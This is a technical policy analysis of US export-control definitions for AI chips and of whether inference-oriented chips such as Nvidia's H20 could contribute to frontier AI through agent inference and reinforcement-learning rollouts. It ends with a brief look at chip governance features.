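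Total DRAM bandwidth is the combined rate at which a chip exchanges data with all its dynamic random-access memory, the standard type of working memory. It includes HBM in the same package and separate memory such as GDDR. Memory that the chip reaches over an interconnect is excluded only if the manufacturer has already counted that traffic in the interconnect bandwidth, so a manufacturer cannot leave memory out of both totals.

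The limits fit the chips that BIS wanted to allow:

| Chip | TPP | Memory bandwidth (GB/s) | Below both limits? |
|---|---|---|---|
| H20 | 2,368 | 4,000 | yes |
| H200 | about 15,840 | 4,800 | yes |
| AMD MI325X | about 20,900 | 6,000 | yes |
| B300 | about 55,900 | 8,000 | no |

BIS names the H200 and MI325X as examples, and the TPP limit is less than 1% above AMD's chip.

The 6,500 figure is a ceiling for lenient treatment, and it matters only for chips that already need a licence. Exceeding it does not by itself bring a chip under control. Two imaginary chips, each with a memory bandwidth of 8,000 GB per second, illustrate this. One has a TPP of 15,000, so it needs a licence because of its computing power, and BIS will presume denial because of its fast memory. The other has a TPP of 2,300 and a density of 2.9. Although it has twice the H20's memory bandwidth, 3A090 does not cover it,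 so the ceiling does not apply and the chip would need a licence only under a letter like the one of April 2025.

Case-by-case review also requires an independent US laboratory to check samples from every shipment, including their TPP and memory bandwidth. The exporter has to list remote users in China and several other countries, and show that sales to China will not delay orders from US customers. The total TPP of the product sent to China may not exceed half the total the manufacturer has shipped to customers in the United States.

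That last condition could exclude the H20, which Nvidia made for China. If Nvidia has sold no H20s in the United States, half of the H20's US shipments is zero, so no H20 exports could qualify. A chip with more than six times the H20's TPP could then get a more favourable review.

### The H20's status today

The H20 still falls outside the published definitions in 3A090. It belongs in 3A991.p, which starts at 8 trillion operations per second. The H20 performs 37 times that many at 8 bits. BIS controls 3A991.p only for anti-terrorism reasons, which do not require a licence for ordinary sales to China. The licence requirement for the H20 comes from the April 2025 letter.

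It is therefore doubtful that the January 2026 rule applies to the H20. BIS's summary mentions "less advanced chips" than the H200, which would seem to include the H20, but the operative text sets a review policy for items that need a licence because of their place on the control list. BIS can still approve H20 exports individually, as it did in August 2025. The Congressional Research Service reported in September 2025 that Nvidia needed a licence for the H20 and that the government was willing to grant one. The licence requirement appears to remain in force.

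US permission has led to few sales, partly because China has restricted purchases. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told Congress in July 2026 that H200 exports to China had been "minimal", according to *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (AsiaOne, 2026). In August, *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) reported the first deliveries to ByteDance and Tencent. Each company could reportedly buy up to 100,000 chips under its US licences, but most had to stay outside mainland China. By 18 November Nvidia had stopped selling AI chips to China, according to *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (Deccan Chronicle, 2026).

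The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has also extended its controls to chips that Chinese companies use abroad. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster's summary, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), data centres have needed a licence since 19 November to use "advanced computing items" to supply significant computing power to companies headquartered in China. In guidance from May, BIS (2026) used the same term for items in 3A090.a, 3A090.b and related entries. If the term means the same in the new rule, a data centre in Malaysia could rent H20s to a Chinese developer without this licence, but would need one for H200s.

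Any law that defined the chips it covers only by reference to 3A090 would have the same gap. A bill in Congress written that way would leave out the H20, even though Nvidia needs a licence to export it to China.

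## Whether inference scaling makes such chips matter

Leaving the H20 out of a law matters only if the chip can contribute to frontier AI. It might do so through inference scaling, if extra computation at inference makes a trained model much more capable and inference-oriented chips are a practical way to provide that computation.

### Inference as a substitute for training

Toby Ord (2025), in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*, examined what the shift would mean for regulators. Many rules pick out potentially dangerous models by the computing that went into training them. The EU's AI Act, for example, uses a threshold of 10²⁵ operations. Ord pointed out that a developer could stay below such a threshold and make up the difference afterwards. He offered a rule of thumb, counted in orders of magnitude (factors of ten):

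$$\text{effective orders} = \text{orders of pre-training} + 0.7 \times \text{orders of inference}$$

Suppose a developer trains a model with 10²⁴ operations and then runs it with 10,000 times the usual inference computing. The model gains 0.7 × 4 = 2.8 orders of magnitude, so it performs like one trained with about 6 × 10²⁶ operations. Ord rounds this to 10²⁷.

If inference scaling makes each task take 100 times as much computing, the same chips can handle only 1% as many tasks at once. Someone who steals a model's weights, or downloads them legally, still has to pay for that inference. In *Inference Scaling and AI Governance* (2025, revised October), Ord concluded that having the weights would matter somewhat less and having the chips to run them would matter more. He made an exception for people who want only a few answers, such as how to obtain a biological weapon. They can spend heavily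 on those few tasks, so a weaker model might be enough.

This seems to favour controls on inference chips, but Ord expected chip export controls to become less effective at limiting the spread of AI. Inference does not need one enormous data centre, so many more companies can supply it. So inference chips could become both more important and harder to track.

Lennart Heim, a researcher at RAND, was more optimistic about controls in the ChinaTalk interview *AI Geopolitics in the Age of Test-Time Compute*. He argued that a company with ten times its competitor's computing power has, in effect, ten times as many AI agents working for it, including on AI research. (An agent is a model that works through a task in many steps, often using tools such as a web browser or code interpreter.) But he expected inference scaling to exist alongside pre-training rather than replace it, because larger models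 tend to reason better.

Venkat Somala extended the point about research in *Ban the H20*, a guest post on ChinaTalk. He argued that more inference lets more automated researchers work in parallel, and that their early discoveries could improve the next generation, so even a small lead might compound. In early 2025 this was mostly a forecast.

### What agents achieved in 2026

By September 2026, a group of about 10,000 AI agents working at the same time had solved one of the most famous open problems in mathematics, according to OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026). They proved that the equations of fluid motion can break down, with speeds growing without bound. The agents took 88 hours and generated about 130 billion tokens, and another model then spent 17 hours converting the proof into a form that a computer could check.

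OpenAI executives put the cost in the "millions of dollars", according to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026). That is consistent with an estimate based on the public price of GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's best released model at the time. The software developer Simon Willison calculated that the 300 billion tokens OpenAI used across all the problems it tried would cost $15 million at that price. The share for Navier–Stokes would be about $6.5 million.

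Other results needed far less. In the same effort, nearly 100 agents took about 50 hours to settle a related question about fluids without viscosity. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reports an attack on HAWK, a digital signature scheme that was a candidate for a US standard. Several agents running Claude Mythos Preview found and verified the attack in about 60 hours, for about $100,000 at Anthropic's usage prices. The attack cut the expected work of breaking the smallest version of HAWK from 2⁶⁴ steps to 2³⁸. A researcher with no expertise in this branch of cryptography gave occasional guidance, mostly on project management.

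A second cryptographic result, on a weakened version of the widely used AES cipher, also cost about $100,000 and took a billion output tokens, less than a hundredth of the Navier–Stokes total.

These cases show what large amounts of inference can do, but not how much the results depended on the amount. Nobody has reported giving the Navier–Stokes problem to the same model with a tenth of the agents. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) did vary the token budget. It gave agents a fixed set of narrow cybersecurity tasks, and the share they solved rose steadily as they used more tokens. Agents solved about 8% of the tasks only when they could use 10 million tokens or more, and some of these took up to 50 million. On a public test of software engineering, raising the budget from 1 million to 10 million tokens improved performance by about 25%.

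### How many H20s would 10,000 agents need?

OpenAI has not disclosed the size of its model, so an estimate for the H20 needs a stand-in. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a mixture-of-experts model with 1.6 trillion parameters and publicly available weights, is a good candidate. LMSYS's *Pushing the Limits of Serving DeepSeek‑V4‑Pro* (2026), a follow-up to Ant Group's work on DeepSeek-R1, gives detailed speeds for this model on the later 141 GB version of the H20.

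Suppose each of the 10,000 agents generates 50 tokens per second, or 500,000 per second in total. With eight streams per chip and prompts of about 4,000 tokens, each H20 generated 397 tokens per second, which is just under 50 per stream. The agents would therefore need

$$500{,}000 \div 397 \approx 1{,}260 \text{ chips},$$

or about 160 servers. The assumed speed is close to what OpenAI's agents achieved. They produced 130 billion tokens in 88 hours, an average of 410,000 per second, which about 1,030 H20s could match.

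Dividing by a chip's highest published speed would give a lower chip count, but chips reach that speed by serving more agents at once, each more slowly. The table shows this trade-off, using the 2025 results from Zhang and colleagues for DeepSeek-R1 on the original H20 and the LMSYS results for V4-Pro. The last column divides 10,000 agents by the number of streams per chip.

| Model | Prompt length (tokens) | Streams per chip | Tokens per second, per chip | Tokens per second, per agent | Chips for 10,000 agents |
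|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1 | 4,000 | 48 | 714 | 15 | 210 |
| R1 | 4,000 | 12 | 423 | 35 | 830 |
| R1 | 4,000 | 1 | 52 | 52 | 10,000 |
| V4-Pro | 4,000 | 32 | 760 | 24 | 310 |
| V4-Pro | 4,000 | 8 | 397 | 50 | 1,250 |
| V4-Pro | 128,000 | 8 | 365 | 46 | 1,250 |
| V4-Pro | 1 million | 2 | 107 | 53 | 5,000 |

In 2025, an operator who wanted about 50 tokens per second for each agent had to give nearly every agent its own chip. A year later one chip could serve eight agents, partly because newer chips had more and faster memory. Successive software improvements also helped a lot, raising V4-Pro's output on the same hardware from 320 to 703 tokens per second with 32 streams per chip. H20s already in China have thus become more useful since Nvidia sold them.

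The estimate of 1,260 chips could be too low, since OpenAI's model may need much more computing power than V4-Pro, or too high, since agents often wait for a program to finish or a message to arrive. It also leaves out prefill, the reading of input, which is the H20's weak point. At best, a server with eight of the original H20s read 8,450 tokens per second. If the agents read one new token for every token they write, prefill adds about 470 chips, and if they read three, it adds about 1,400. These figures assume that the system stores what each agent has already read.

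The total is then roughly 1,700 to 2,700 chips. StepFun estimated that an H20 costs $0.80 an hour. At that rate, 2,700 of them would cost about $190,000 for 88 hours, compared with $6.5 million for the same output at OpenAI's public prices. The cluster would also be no larger than about 2,700 H20s, the size at which US rules start to treat a Chinese installation as a supercomputer.

The smaller projects would hardly need a cluster. Sixteen H20s could run 128 agents at this speed, which is more agents than OpenAI used for its result on fluids without viscosity. They could also generate the billion tokens used in the AES attack in under two days.

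Chinese companies have far more H20s than any of these projects would take. The Institute for Progress (IFP) estimated that about a million were already in China in 2025. The size of the stock matters more for how many projects can run at once. A million H20s with 141 GB each would have enough memory for about 8 million agents like those in the example. For comparison, *The finances of AI*, by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI computing, estimates that all the memory shipped through 2027 could run 33 million to 171 million frontier-model agents.

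### Who supplies the model?

Inference chips are of little use without a capable model to run. OpenAI solved Navier–Stokes with an unreleased model "significantly more capable than GPT‑6 Astra". The company was still training the model during the project and switched the agents to a newer version partway through. The owner of 2,700 H20s could have run as many agents, but without as capable a model.

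A company can get a model without training one, either by downloading published weights, such as DeepSeek's, or by stealing unpublished ones. In the ChinaTalk interview, Heim stressed that training may take tens of thousands of chips but the result is only a file. At 4 bits per weight, DeepSeek's V4-Pro is about 800 GB and fits on a single server with eight of the later H20s. If a Chinese company stole the weights of a leading American model, a stock of H20s would let it deploy the model widely and immediately.

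Without theft, the owner would have to compensate for a weaker model with more inference. Ruiloba Portilla (2026), in *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, compared published scores with the computing used to reach them. On GPQA Diamond, a test of difficult science questions, models trained with about 10²⁵ operations reached 70% with 111,300 tokens. Models trained with a tenth as many operations needed 1.6 million tokens to reach the same score. That is a factor of 14, or about 1.2 orders of magnitude, though the paper gives it as 1.4 orders. Ord's rule of thumb implies a factor of 27.

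Applying these factors to the 1,260 chips in the example gives about 18,000 to 34,000 H20s. A large Chinese company could afford that many, so on this estimate inference chips could close a tenfold gap in training.

The estimate is probably too optimistic for research problems, which are much harder than exam questions. Ruiloba Portilla also compared two OpenAI models released on the same day, gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b. The larger model had nine times as much training and scored higher on every test at every inference budget. It also gained about five times as much from each extra token on SciCode, a test of scientific programming, though the smaller model gained more per token on tau2-bench, an easier test. Extra inference therefore seems to help a weaker model least on the difficult tasks that would count as frontier results.

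### Diminishing returns

Even with a good model, each further gain takes more tokens than the last. AISI found that success rises roughly with the logarithm of the number of tokens, so each doubling of tokens adds about the same amount. Ruiloba Portilla found that models from every half-year studied eventually stopped improving as they used more tokens, though on some tests newer models could use more before reaching that point.

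The diminishing returns to inference scaling weaken the case for treating inference chips as a bottleneck. If a tenfold increase in tokens improves performance by 25%, a doubling improves it by only 7% or 8%. An operator who loses half its chips loses one doubling, and can often avoid even that by moving chips from less important work. A shortage therefore has little effect on the best result the operator can get on a single task, but it reduces the number of tasks the operator can run in proportion to the chips lost.

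Small gains can still be decisive when the operator needs only one success and can recognise it. If an agent solves a problem on average once in every 1,000 independent attempts, 100 attempts have about a 10% chance of producing a solution, 1,000 have a 63% chance, and 10,000 almost always succeed. Real attempts share the same model and tend to fail in the same ways, so additional attempts help less than this. But the example helps explain why Ord expects inference scaling to work best in fields such as mathematics and programming, where answers can be checked.

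The results from 2026 fit this pattern. A computer checked the Navier–Stokes proof, and Anthropic could test the HAWK attack by running it. The attack on AES was impractical to run, and two researchers needed nearly a month to convince themselves it was correct. Where checking is that slow, more chips would mainly add to the number of answers waiting to be checked.

### Stronger chips serve more agents

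Chips with more computing speed overtake the H20 when they process many streams at once, so frontier developers with a choice would rarely pick it. LMSYS's *Deploying DeepSeek on GB200 NVL72 with PD and Large Scale EP* (2025) reports 13,386 output tokens per second for each GB200, a chip from the generation after Hopper. That is nearly 19 times the H20's best result for a model of the same design, although the GB200 test used prompts half as long. The GB200 probably could not keep up that rate while giving every agent 50 tokens per second, because the highest total output usually comes with slower individual streams. If it could, 37 GB200s would do the work of 1,260 H20s.

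The H20's value to a Chinese company depends on what other chips it can get. According to IFP, Huawei's Ascend 910C, China's best chip in 2025, had about 60% of the H100's inference performance, and Huawei could make only a limited number. An H20 could therefore be valuable in China even though an American developer with GB200s would have no use for it.

H20s are also surprisingly fast at running a single agent. LMSYS measured up to 271 tokens per second for a single stream on eight H20s, against a reported 384 on Nvidia's B300, which has about 46 times the peak computing speed at the precisions used. The figures come from separate tests, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that a long chain of reasoning, in which each step depends on the one before, would take only about 40% longer on H20s. Running at this speed ties up eight chips per agent, so 10,000 agents would need 80,000 H20s.

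### Ordinary customers

Most of the inference that AI companies sell goes to everyday requests, such as recipes, summaries and help with code, rather than to famous mathematical problems. Answering these requests does not make a chip relevant to frontier AI. The companies' spending shows roughly how much computing goes to customers.

| Company and year | Research and training | Inference for customers |
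|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | $4.0 billion (69%) | $1.8 billion (31%) |
| OpenAI, 2025 | about 60% | about 40% |
| Anthropic, 2025 | $4.1 billion (60%) | $2.7 billion (40%) |

These figures come from Epoch AI's analyses, which draw largely on press reports. OpenAI's total computing capacity also grew from 0.6 gigawatts at the end of 2024 to an estimated 1.9 gigawatts a year later, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation*. If OpenAI divided its power in the same way as its spending, the capacity it uses to serve customers roughly quadrupled in that year.

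Serving customers can still support frontier work indirectly. Heim argued that a company with too few chips has fewer users, and so less revenue and less data for its next model. A company could also quickly move chips from its chatbot to a research project, much as OpenAI moved agents from other problems to Navier–Stokes within days. H20s used mostly for ordinary questions are therefore also a reserve for frontier projects.

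The table also understates how much inference these companies do, because it sorts computing by purpose. The Navier–Stokes project ran a model rather than training one, but it would normally count as research because it evaluated an unreleased model. Epoch AI found that the final training runs of released models account for only a minority of research and development computing at OpenAI and at the Chinese developers MiniMax and Z.ai. The rest includes experiments and unreleased models, and some of it is inference, such as generating rollouts.

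## Whether reinforcement-learning rollouts make such chips matter

Reinforcement learning uses inference during training, so the H20 could help produce frontier models as well as run them. How much it could help depends on how much of reinforcement learning consists of rollouts, how well the H20 handles them, and how much of a model's total computing goes to reinforcement learning.

### One iteration of reinforcement learning

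*Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (Gholipour, Assuncao and colleagues, 2026) divides each training iteration into four steps. Suppose a developer trains a model on mathematics, with 512 problems per iteration and 16 attempts at each.

1. The model generates the rollouts, 8,192 in total. Attempts at the same problem differ because the model picks each token partly at random.
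2. A program scores each rollout, for instance with 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. If no program can check the answer, another model can act as judge.
3. The training software updates the weights so that the better attempts become more likely.
4. The training chips send the new weights to the chips that generate rollouts, and the next iteration begins.

In a common method called group relative policy optimization, the update compares each attempt with the other attempts at the same problem. Leaving out a small constant that prevents division by zero, the formula is

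$$\text{advantage} = \frac{\text{reward} - \text{mean reward of the group}}{\text{standard deviation of the group}}$$

If 4 of the 16 attempts are correct, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. Each correct attempt has an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one has −0.58, so the update shifts the model towards the correct ones. If all 16 attempts are correct, or all 16 are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the rollouts the developer paid for.

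Some training software therefore discards such groups and generates more. In an example configuration in verl's *Recipe* (2025), the instructions for a widely used open-source training program, the model attempts 1,536 problems at a time to fill a training batch of 512, so at most a third of the rollouts reach the update.

Generation is mostly decode, so memory bandwidth is usually the limit. In the update, as in prefill, all the tokens already exist, so the training chips can process them in parallel, and computing speed is the limit. The update also needs more arithmetic per token because it follows a forward pass like the one in inference with a backward pass, which computes how to change each weight and takes about twice as many operations as the forward pass.

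Generation becomes even more memory-bound towards the end of a batch. In *EfficientRollout* (2026), an 8-billion-parameter Llama model finished 99% of its attempts within 30 seconds, but the last one took about 123. For three quarters of that time, the chips were working on at most 1% of the attempts, far too few to keep their arithmetic units busy.

### How much of the time goes to rollouts

Rollouts usually take the largest share of an iteration, but the share varies a lot. The highest detailed figures come from *Seer* (Qin, He and colleagues, 2025), which timed the training of three models at the Chinese developer Moonshot AI, including the company's Kimi K2. Gao and colleagues timed a model learning to repair software as an agent. *KV4-RL* (2026) measured the effect of storing the attention cache at 4 bits instead of 16, which reduces the amount of data the chip has to read.

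| Source | Model | Generating rollouts | Updating weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qin and colleagues | Kimi K2 | 87% | 10% |
| Qin and colleagues | Moonlight | 84% | 14% |
| Qin and colleagues | Qwen2-VL-72B | 63% | 31% |
| Gao and colleagues | Qwen3 8B, software agent | 54% | 23% |
| *KV4-RL* | Qwen3 8B, 16-bit cache | 54% | 29% |
| *KV4-RL* | Qwen3 8B, 4-bit cache | 37% | 40% |

The remaining time goes to jobs such as scoring, copying weights and, for agents, starting the simulated computers they work in. Starting these computers took 15% of the time in the software-repair test.

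Rollouts take up a larger share of reinforcement-learning training when answers are longer. Gholipour and colleagues measured a share of 49% on ordinary requests and 58% on requests that needed long reasoning, and cite figures from other studies of about 70%, 85% and over 90%. According to *SortedRL* (2026), rollouts can take 70% of the computing when answers run to 16,000 tokens, and agents that work over many turns should raise this share.

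Better software lowers the share of time that rollouts take. With the compressed cache, the weight update became the largest single part of the iteration. But rollouts that start with a very high share still take most of the time. Qin and colleagues made generation up to twice as fast, and if Kimi K2's rollouts took half as long, they would still account for 77% of the time.

When the same chips alternate between generating rollouts and training, as in Moonshot's system, the share of time spent on rollouts is also their share of chip-hours. If separate chips do the two jobs, the number assigned to each is a better guide to that share. Alibaba used Gao and colleagues' system to train a model with hundreds of billions of parameters on more than 3,000 GPUs for a week, with five GPUs generating rollouts for every one that updated weights. Even with that ratio, the training GPUs spent up to 62%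 of an iteration waiting for rollouts.

A 75% share for rollouts is therefore plausible for a large reasoning model, and 50% is a reasonable lower case.

### Splitting the work between different chips

Rollouts and weight updates need different hardware, so several groups have put them on different chips. In *StreamRL*, Zhong, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained a 7-billion-parameter model with rollouts on 32 H20s and weight updates on H800s in another data centre. They got 1.23 to 1.31 times as much throughput per unit of hardware cost as with H800s in a single data centre. An H20 server cost 35% as much as an H800 server, so the H20s did not have to be faster to be worth using.

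The distance between the data centres hardly mattered. Rollouts are text, which takes up little space, and the new weights have to be sent only once per iteration. Over a dedicated link of 80 gigabits per second, sending the weights of a 72-billion-parameter model took less than 10 seconds, under 2% of the iteration. That time is consistent with sending each weight at 8 bits; at 16 bits, it would take about 14 seconds. Pre-training would be much harder to split between data centres because its chips have to exchange results constantly.

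A slow link can still delay training. In *AReaL-Hex*, Yan, Jiang and colleagues (2025) connected H20s and H800s at 1.5 GB (about 12 gigabits) per second, and copying weights took 13.5% of the training time. Gao and colleagues avoided most of this kind of delay by sending the weights while rollouts continued, which cut the wait for a 32-billion-parameter model from 157 seconds to under 10.

To keep both groups of chips busy, the developer has to let the H20s start new rollouts with slightly outdated weights before the latest update is finished. Zhong and colleagues found that a model trained on rollouts one version old learned about as well as one trained on fresh rollouts. Gao and colleagues also limited the lag to one version, because allowing two slowed progress later in training.

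#### Agents with many turns

The H20 does much worse when the model acts as an agent over many turns, because such tasks involve a lot of prefill. Gao and colleagues compared six H20s with two H800s, which cost about the same:

- On mathematics tasks with fewer than five turns, the H20s needed only 49% to 79% of the H800s' time. One H800 was therefore worth 1.5 to 2.4 H20s.
- On FrozenLake, a game with 20 to 100 turns, the H800s needed as little as 53% of the H20s' time, which makes one H800 worth up to 5.7 H20s.

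The game result is close to the 6.7-fold difference in computing speed between the chips. The H20 did less work per chip than the H800 even on the mathematics tasks, which suited it, and its advantage was its price.

They also tested a mixture of tasks, with 32 H800s always reserved for training. For the rollouts they tried 72 H800s, 208 H20s, or 64 H800s with 24 H20s, again at about equal cost. The mixed group was fastest, by 12% to 37% over the H800s alone and by 30% to 68% over the H20s alone. The H20s alone were slowest, despite outnumbering the 72 H800s nearly three to one. Adding some H20s helped with the tasks that suited them, but using only H20s for the rollouts was a poor choice.

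#### Rollouts without H20s

Developers can also generate rollouts on chips that are not inference-oriented. Li, Nie and colleagues (2026), in *Reshaping Rollout Workloads for Asynchronous RL Post-Training on Heterogeneous Accelerators*, kept training on H800s and spread rollouts over H800s and two Chinese chips, Huawei's A910X and Iluvatar's BI-V150. As unfinished rollouts grow, their software moves the longest ones to the chips with the fastest memory and keeps the cheap chips busy with many short ones. Compared with the best existing method, this produced up to 48% more tokens per second and finished 95% of rollouts in up to 64% less time.

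The table adds the H20, at StepFun's rental price, to the chips they used.

| Chip | Speed at 16 bits (teraflops) | Memory bandwidth (TB/s) | Price per hour | Bandwidth per dollar-hour (TB/s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BI-V150 | 96 | 0.8 | $0.22 | 3.6 |
| A910X | 313 | 1.9 | $0.67 | 2.9 |
| H800 | 989 | 3.35 | $2.00 | 1.7 |
| H20 | 148 | 4.0 | $0.80 | 5.0 |

The H20 offers the most bandwidth per dollar, but both Chinese chips also beat the H800 on this measure. A group of 16 A910Xs and 16 BI-V150s, with no Nvidia chips, generated the most tokens per dollar of the combinations Li and colleagues tried. *HetRL* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) spread reinforcement learning over mid-range and older GPUs and achieved an average of 3.17 times the throughput of systems designed for identical chips.

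Rollouts are therefore easy to move. That makes H20s useful to a developer who has them, but one without them, or one who wants to avoid a governance feature on them, has other options.

### Reinforcement learning on H20s alone

A developer could also use H20s for the whole loop, including the weight updates, as ByteDance seems to have done. ByteDance Seed's *DAPO* introduced a reinforcement-learning method that raised Qwen2.5-32B, a published Alibaba model, to 50% on the 2024 AIME, a difficult school mathematics competition. The project page lists the hardware as 128 H20s.

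The public training records only partly support this. The runs that verl lists with scores of 50% and 52% used 128 H800s. The listed run on 128 H20s used an early version of the method and scored 44%. These are reproductions, so they don't contradict ByteDance's account of its original run. They at least confirm that H20s alone can train a 32-billion-parameter model with reinforcement learning. The scale was small, though, because 128 H20s have about the same peak computing speed as 19 H100s.

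#### How many H20s replace an H100?

The chips' specifications give a best case for the H20. If memory bandwidth alone limits rollouts, 0.84 H20s can do the work of one H100 (3.35 ÷ 4.0). If computing speed alone limits the updates, it takes 6.7 H20s (990 ÷ 148). When rollouts take a share *s* of the chip-hours on H100s, the number of H20s needed to replace each H100 is

$$0.84s + 6.7(1 - s).$$

With a 75% share for rollouts, this gives

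$$0.75 \times 0.84 + 0.25 \times 6.7 \approx 2.3.$$

If rollouts make up 50% of a reinforcement-learning run, replacing each H100 takes about 3.8 H20s. Pre-training has no rollouts, so it takes the full 6.7. A developer who would otherwise use 1,000 H100s for reinforcement learning would need 2,300 to 3,800 H20s, depending on the rollout share, compared with 6,700 for a pre-training run of the same size.

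This is the best case for the H20 because it ignores prefill and assumes batches too small to benefit from the H100's faster computation. Rollout batches often start with hundreds of attempts, and for a dense 70-billion-parameter model, the H100 overtakes the H20 at about 44 streams.

Measured speeds raise the number of H20s needed to match an H800. Yan and colleagues published the cost per token of generating rollouts and of training on each chip. Dividing these costs by the rental prices they used shows that an H20 generated rollouts about 95% as fast as an H800 but trained only 11% as fast. Matching one H800 therefore takes 1.05 H20s for rollouts instead of the theoretical 0.84, and 8.9 for training instead of 6.7. The next table uses these measured figures and the results for agents from Gao and colleagues, but keeps the theoretical 6.7 for weight updates in the agent tasks.

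| Type of rollout | H20s per H100 for rollouts | Whole loop, 75% rollouts | Whole loop, 50% rollouts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best case | 0.84 | 2.3 | 3.8 |
| Mathematics, one turn | 1.05 | 3.0 | 5.0 |
| Mathematics, a few turns | 1.5 to 2.4 | 2.8 to 3.5 | 4.1 to 4.5 |
| Game with many turns | up to 5.7 | up to 5.9 | up to 6.2 |

The H20 loses nearly all its advantage when agents take many turns, and reinforcement learning on it then costs almost as much as pre-training. This matters because developers increasingly train models to work as agents.

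Yan and colleagues also ran the whole reinforcement-learning loop on H20s alone and on H800s alone, with the same budget for each. The H20s took about 1.5 times as long with a 14-billion-parameter model and 2.1 times as long with a 7-billion-parameter one. At their prices, an H800 cost as much as 2.85 H20s, so each H800 did the work of roughly four to six H20s. The H20s did worse than their separate speeds for rollouts and training would suggest. Yan and colleagues attribute part of this shortfall to the difficulty of training across so many chips. Five H20s have about the same listed computing speed as one of their H800s but could not match it in practice.

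### Is it enough to cover the training chips?

Rollouts contribute to training only when a chip uses them to update the weights. Lawmakers could therefore argue that a requirement for governance features needs to cover only the powerful chips that do the updates. Every reinforcement-learning run would still use a chip with these features, and the H20 could be left out.

Suppose a run would take 1,000 H100s, and the developer moves the rollouts to H20s under the best-case assumptions. A requirement limited to the H100s would then cover the following:

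| | 75% rollouts | 50% rollouts |
|---|---|---|
| H100s for weight updates | 250 | 500 |
| H20s for rollouts | 630 | 420 |
| Share of chips covered | 28% | 54% |
| Share of total TPP covered | 73% | 89% |

The requirement could miss most of the chips used in the run. An overseer who estimated the run's size from the time spent on covered chips would count only a quarter to a half of the original H100 hours.

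The gap is smaller when measured in operations. An update takes about three times as many operations per token as generation, so if the developer uses every rollout, about 75% of the operations run on the training chips. If the developer discards two thirds of the rollouts, as in verl's example configuration, the figure is about 50%. The training chips also process every rollout that affects the model. In a split system, governance features on the training chips alone would therefore cover every change to the weights, though they would leave out much of the hardware.

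The argument is weaker against a developer who uses no H100s at all. In the best case, 2.3 H20s cost about $28,000 at the Institute for Progress's figure of $12,000 each, which is within the $25,000 to $30,000 price range of one H100. Judging by Yan and colleagues' end-to-end tests, a run on H20s would take up to about twice as long for the same money. That would deter a company that only wants to save money, but probably not one determined to hide its training. The slowdown would be larger for agents with many turns.

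The bottleneck may also persist at larger scale. These tests used models of at most 14 billion parameters, and ByteDance's run used 128 chips. A frontier developer would have to coordinate weight updates across thousands of H20s, and the trouble Yan and colleagues had with far fewer suggests that the penalty would grow.

Requiring governance features on the H20 would keep developers from avoiding those features by doing all their reinforcement learning on H20s. It would add less when a developer uses H20s only for rollouts and updates the weights on H100s. The developer could move the rollouts to Huawei or Iluvatar chips, which a US requirement on American chips would not cover, and the weight updates would run on covered H100s either way.

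### How large reinforcement learning is relative to pre-training

All these figures cover only reinforcement learning. To build an entire model on H20s, a developer would also have to pre-train it on them, unless it started from a model that someone else had already pre-trained.

The first reasoning models used very little computing for reinforcement learning compared with pre-training, but developers have since increased the amount quickly. According to the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models*, OpenAI scaled up pre-training by a factor of a million between GPT-1 and GPT-4, but further scaling then slowed, and leading developers turned to reinforcement learning on models they had already pre-trained. Kourabi and Patel (2026), writing for SemiAnalysis, attributed the major capability gains of the preceding months to more computing for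 reinforcement learning.

Figures for individual models are scarce. The clearest example is Composer 1.5, a programming model from the software company Cursor. *Post-Training Is the Moat* (2026), an article on the website of the marketing agency Digital Applied, reports that Cursor disclosed using more computing for reinforcement learning than went into pre-training the base model. The article concludes that this is now true of frontier laboratories in general. One company's programming model is not enough evidence for that, especially since reinforcement learning can more easily exceed pre-training when the base model is small.

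Research on how best to divide a training budget is mixed. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) found that, for a model with 20 million parameters, the best share for reinforcement learning rose from 5% to 32% as the total budget grew. But in the mathematical model of *An Analytical Model of Compute-limited Multistage Training Pipelines* (2026), pre-training always received the largest share, and the best share for reinforcement learning rose and then fell. Both studies are far removed from frontier training. Epoch AI considers the public data on scaling reinforcement learning thin, and thinks the method has probably become much more efficient since OpenAI's early reasoning models, o1 and o3.

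Reinforcement learning's share of operations also understates its share of chip time. In its cost estimates, Epoch AI assumes that chips reach 5% to 20% of their peak speed in reinforcement learning, compared with 15% to 35% in pre-training. At the midpoints of these ranges, each operation takes twice as much chip time in reinforcement learning. If a model used equal numbers of operations for both, reinforcement learning would take up two thirds of the chip-hours. A 32% share of operations would become 48% of chip-hours.

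The same formula applies to a whole model when *s* is the rollouts' share of all chip-hours. The table assumes that rollouts take 75% of reinforcement learning and uses the best-case speeds.

| Reinforcement learning's share of chip-hours | Rollouts' share of chip-hours | H20s needed per H100 |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 8% | 6.3 |
| 33% | 25% | 5.2 |
| 50% | 38% | 4.5 |
| 67% | 50% | 3.8 |

Reinforcement learning would have to take up about half of a model's chip-hours before rollouts accounted for more than a third of the total. Even then, a developer using only H20s would need at least 4.5 of them to replace each H100, mostly because of pre-training.

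The H20 is most useful to a developer who can skip pre-training, as ByteDance did by starting from Alibaba's published weights. Such a developer needs 2.3 H20s to match one H100 in the best case, and four to six according to the end-to-end tests.

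## What governance features could do on an inference chip

The H20 can contribute to frontier AI mainly by running pre-trained models and generating rollouts for reinforcement learning. A governance feature on such a chip could detect diversion, by checking whether the chip has left its approved location or owner, or govern use, by identifying or limiting what the chip runs.

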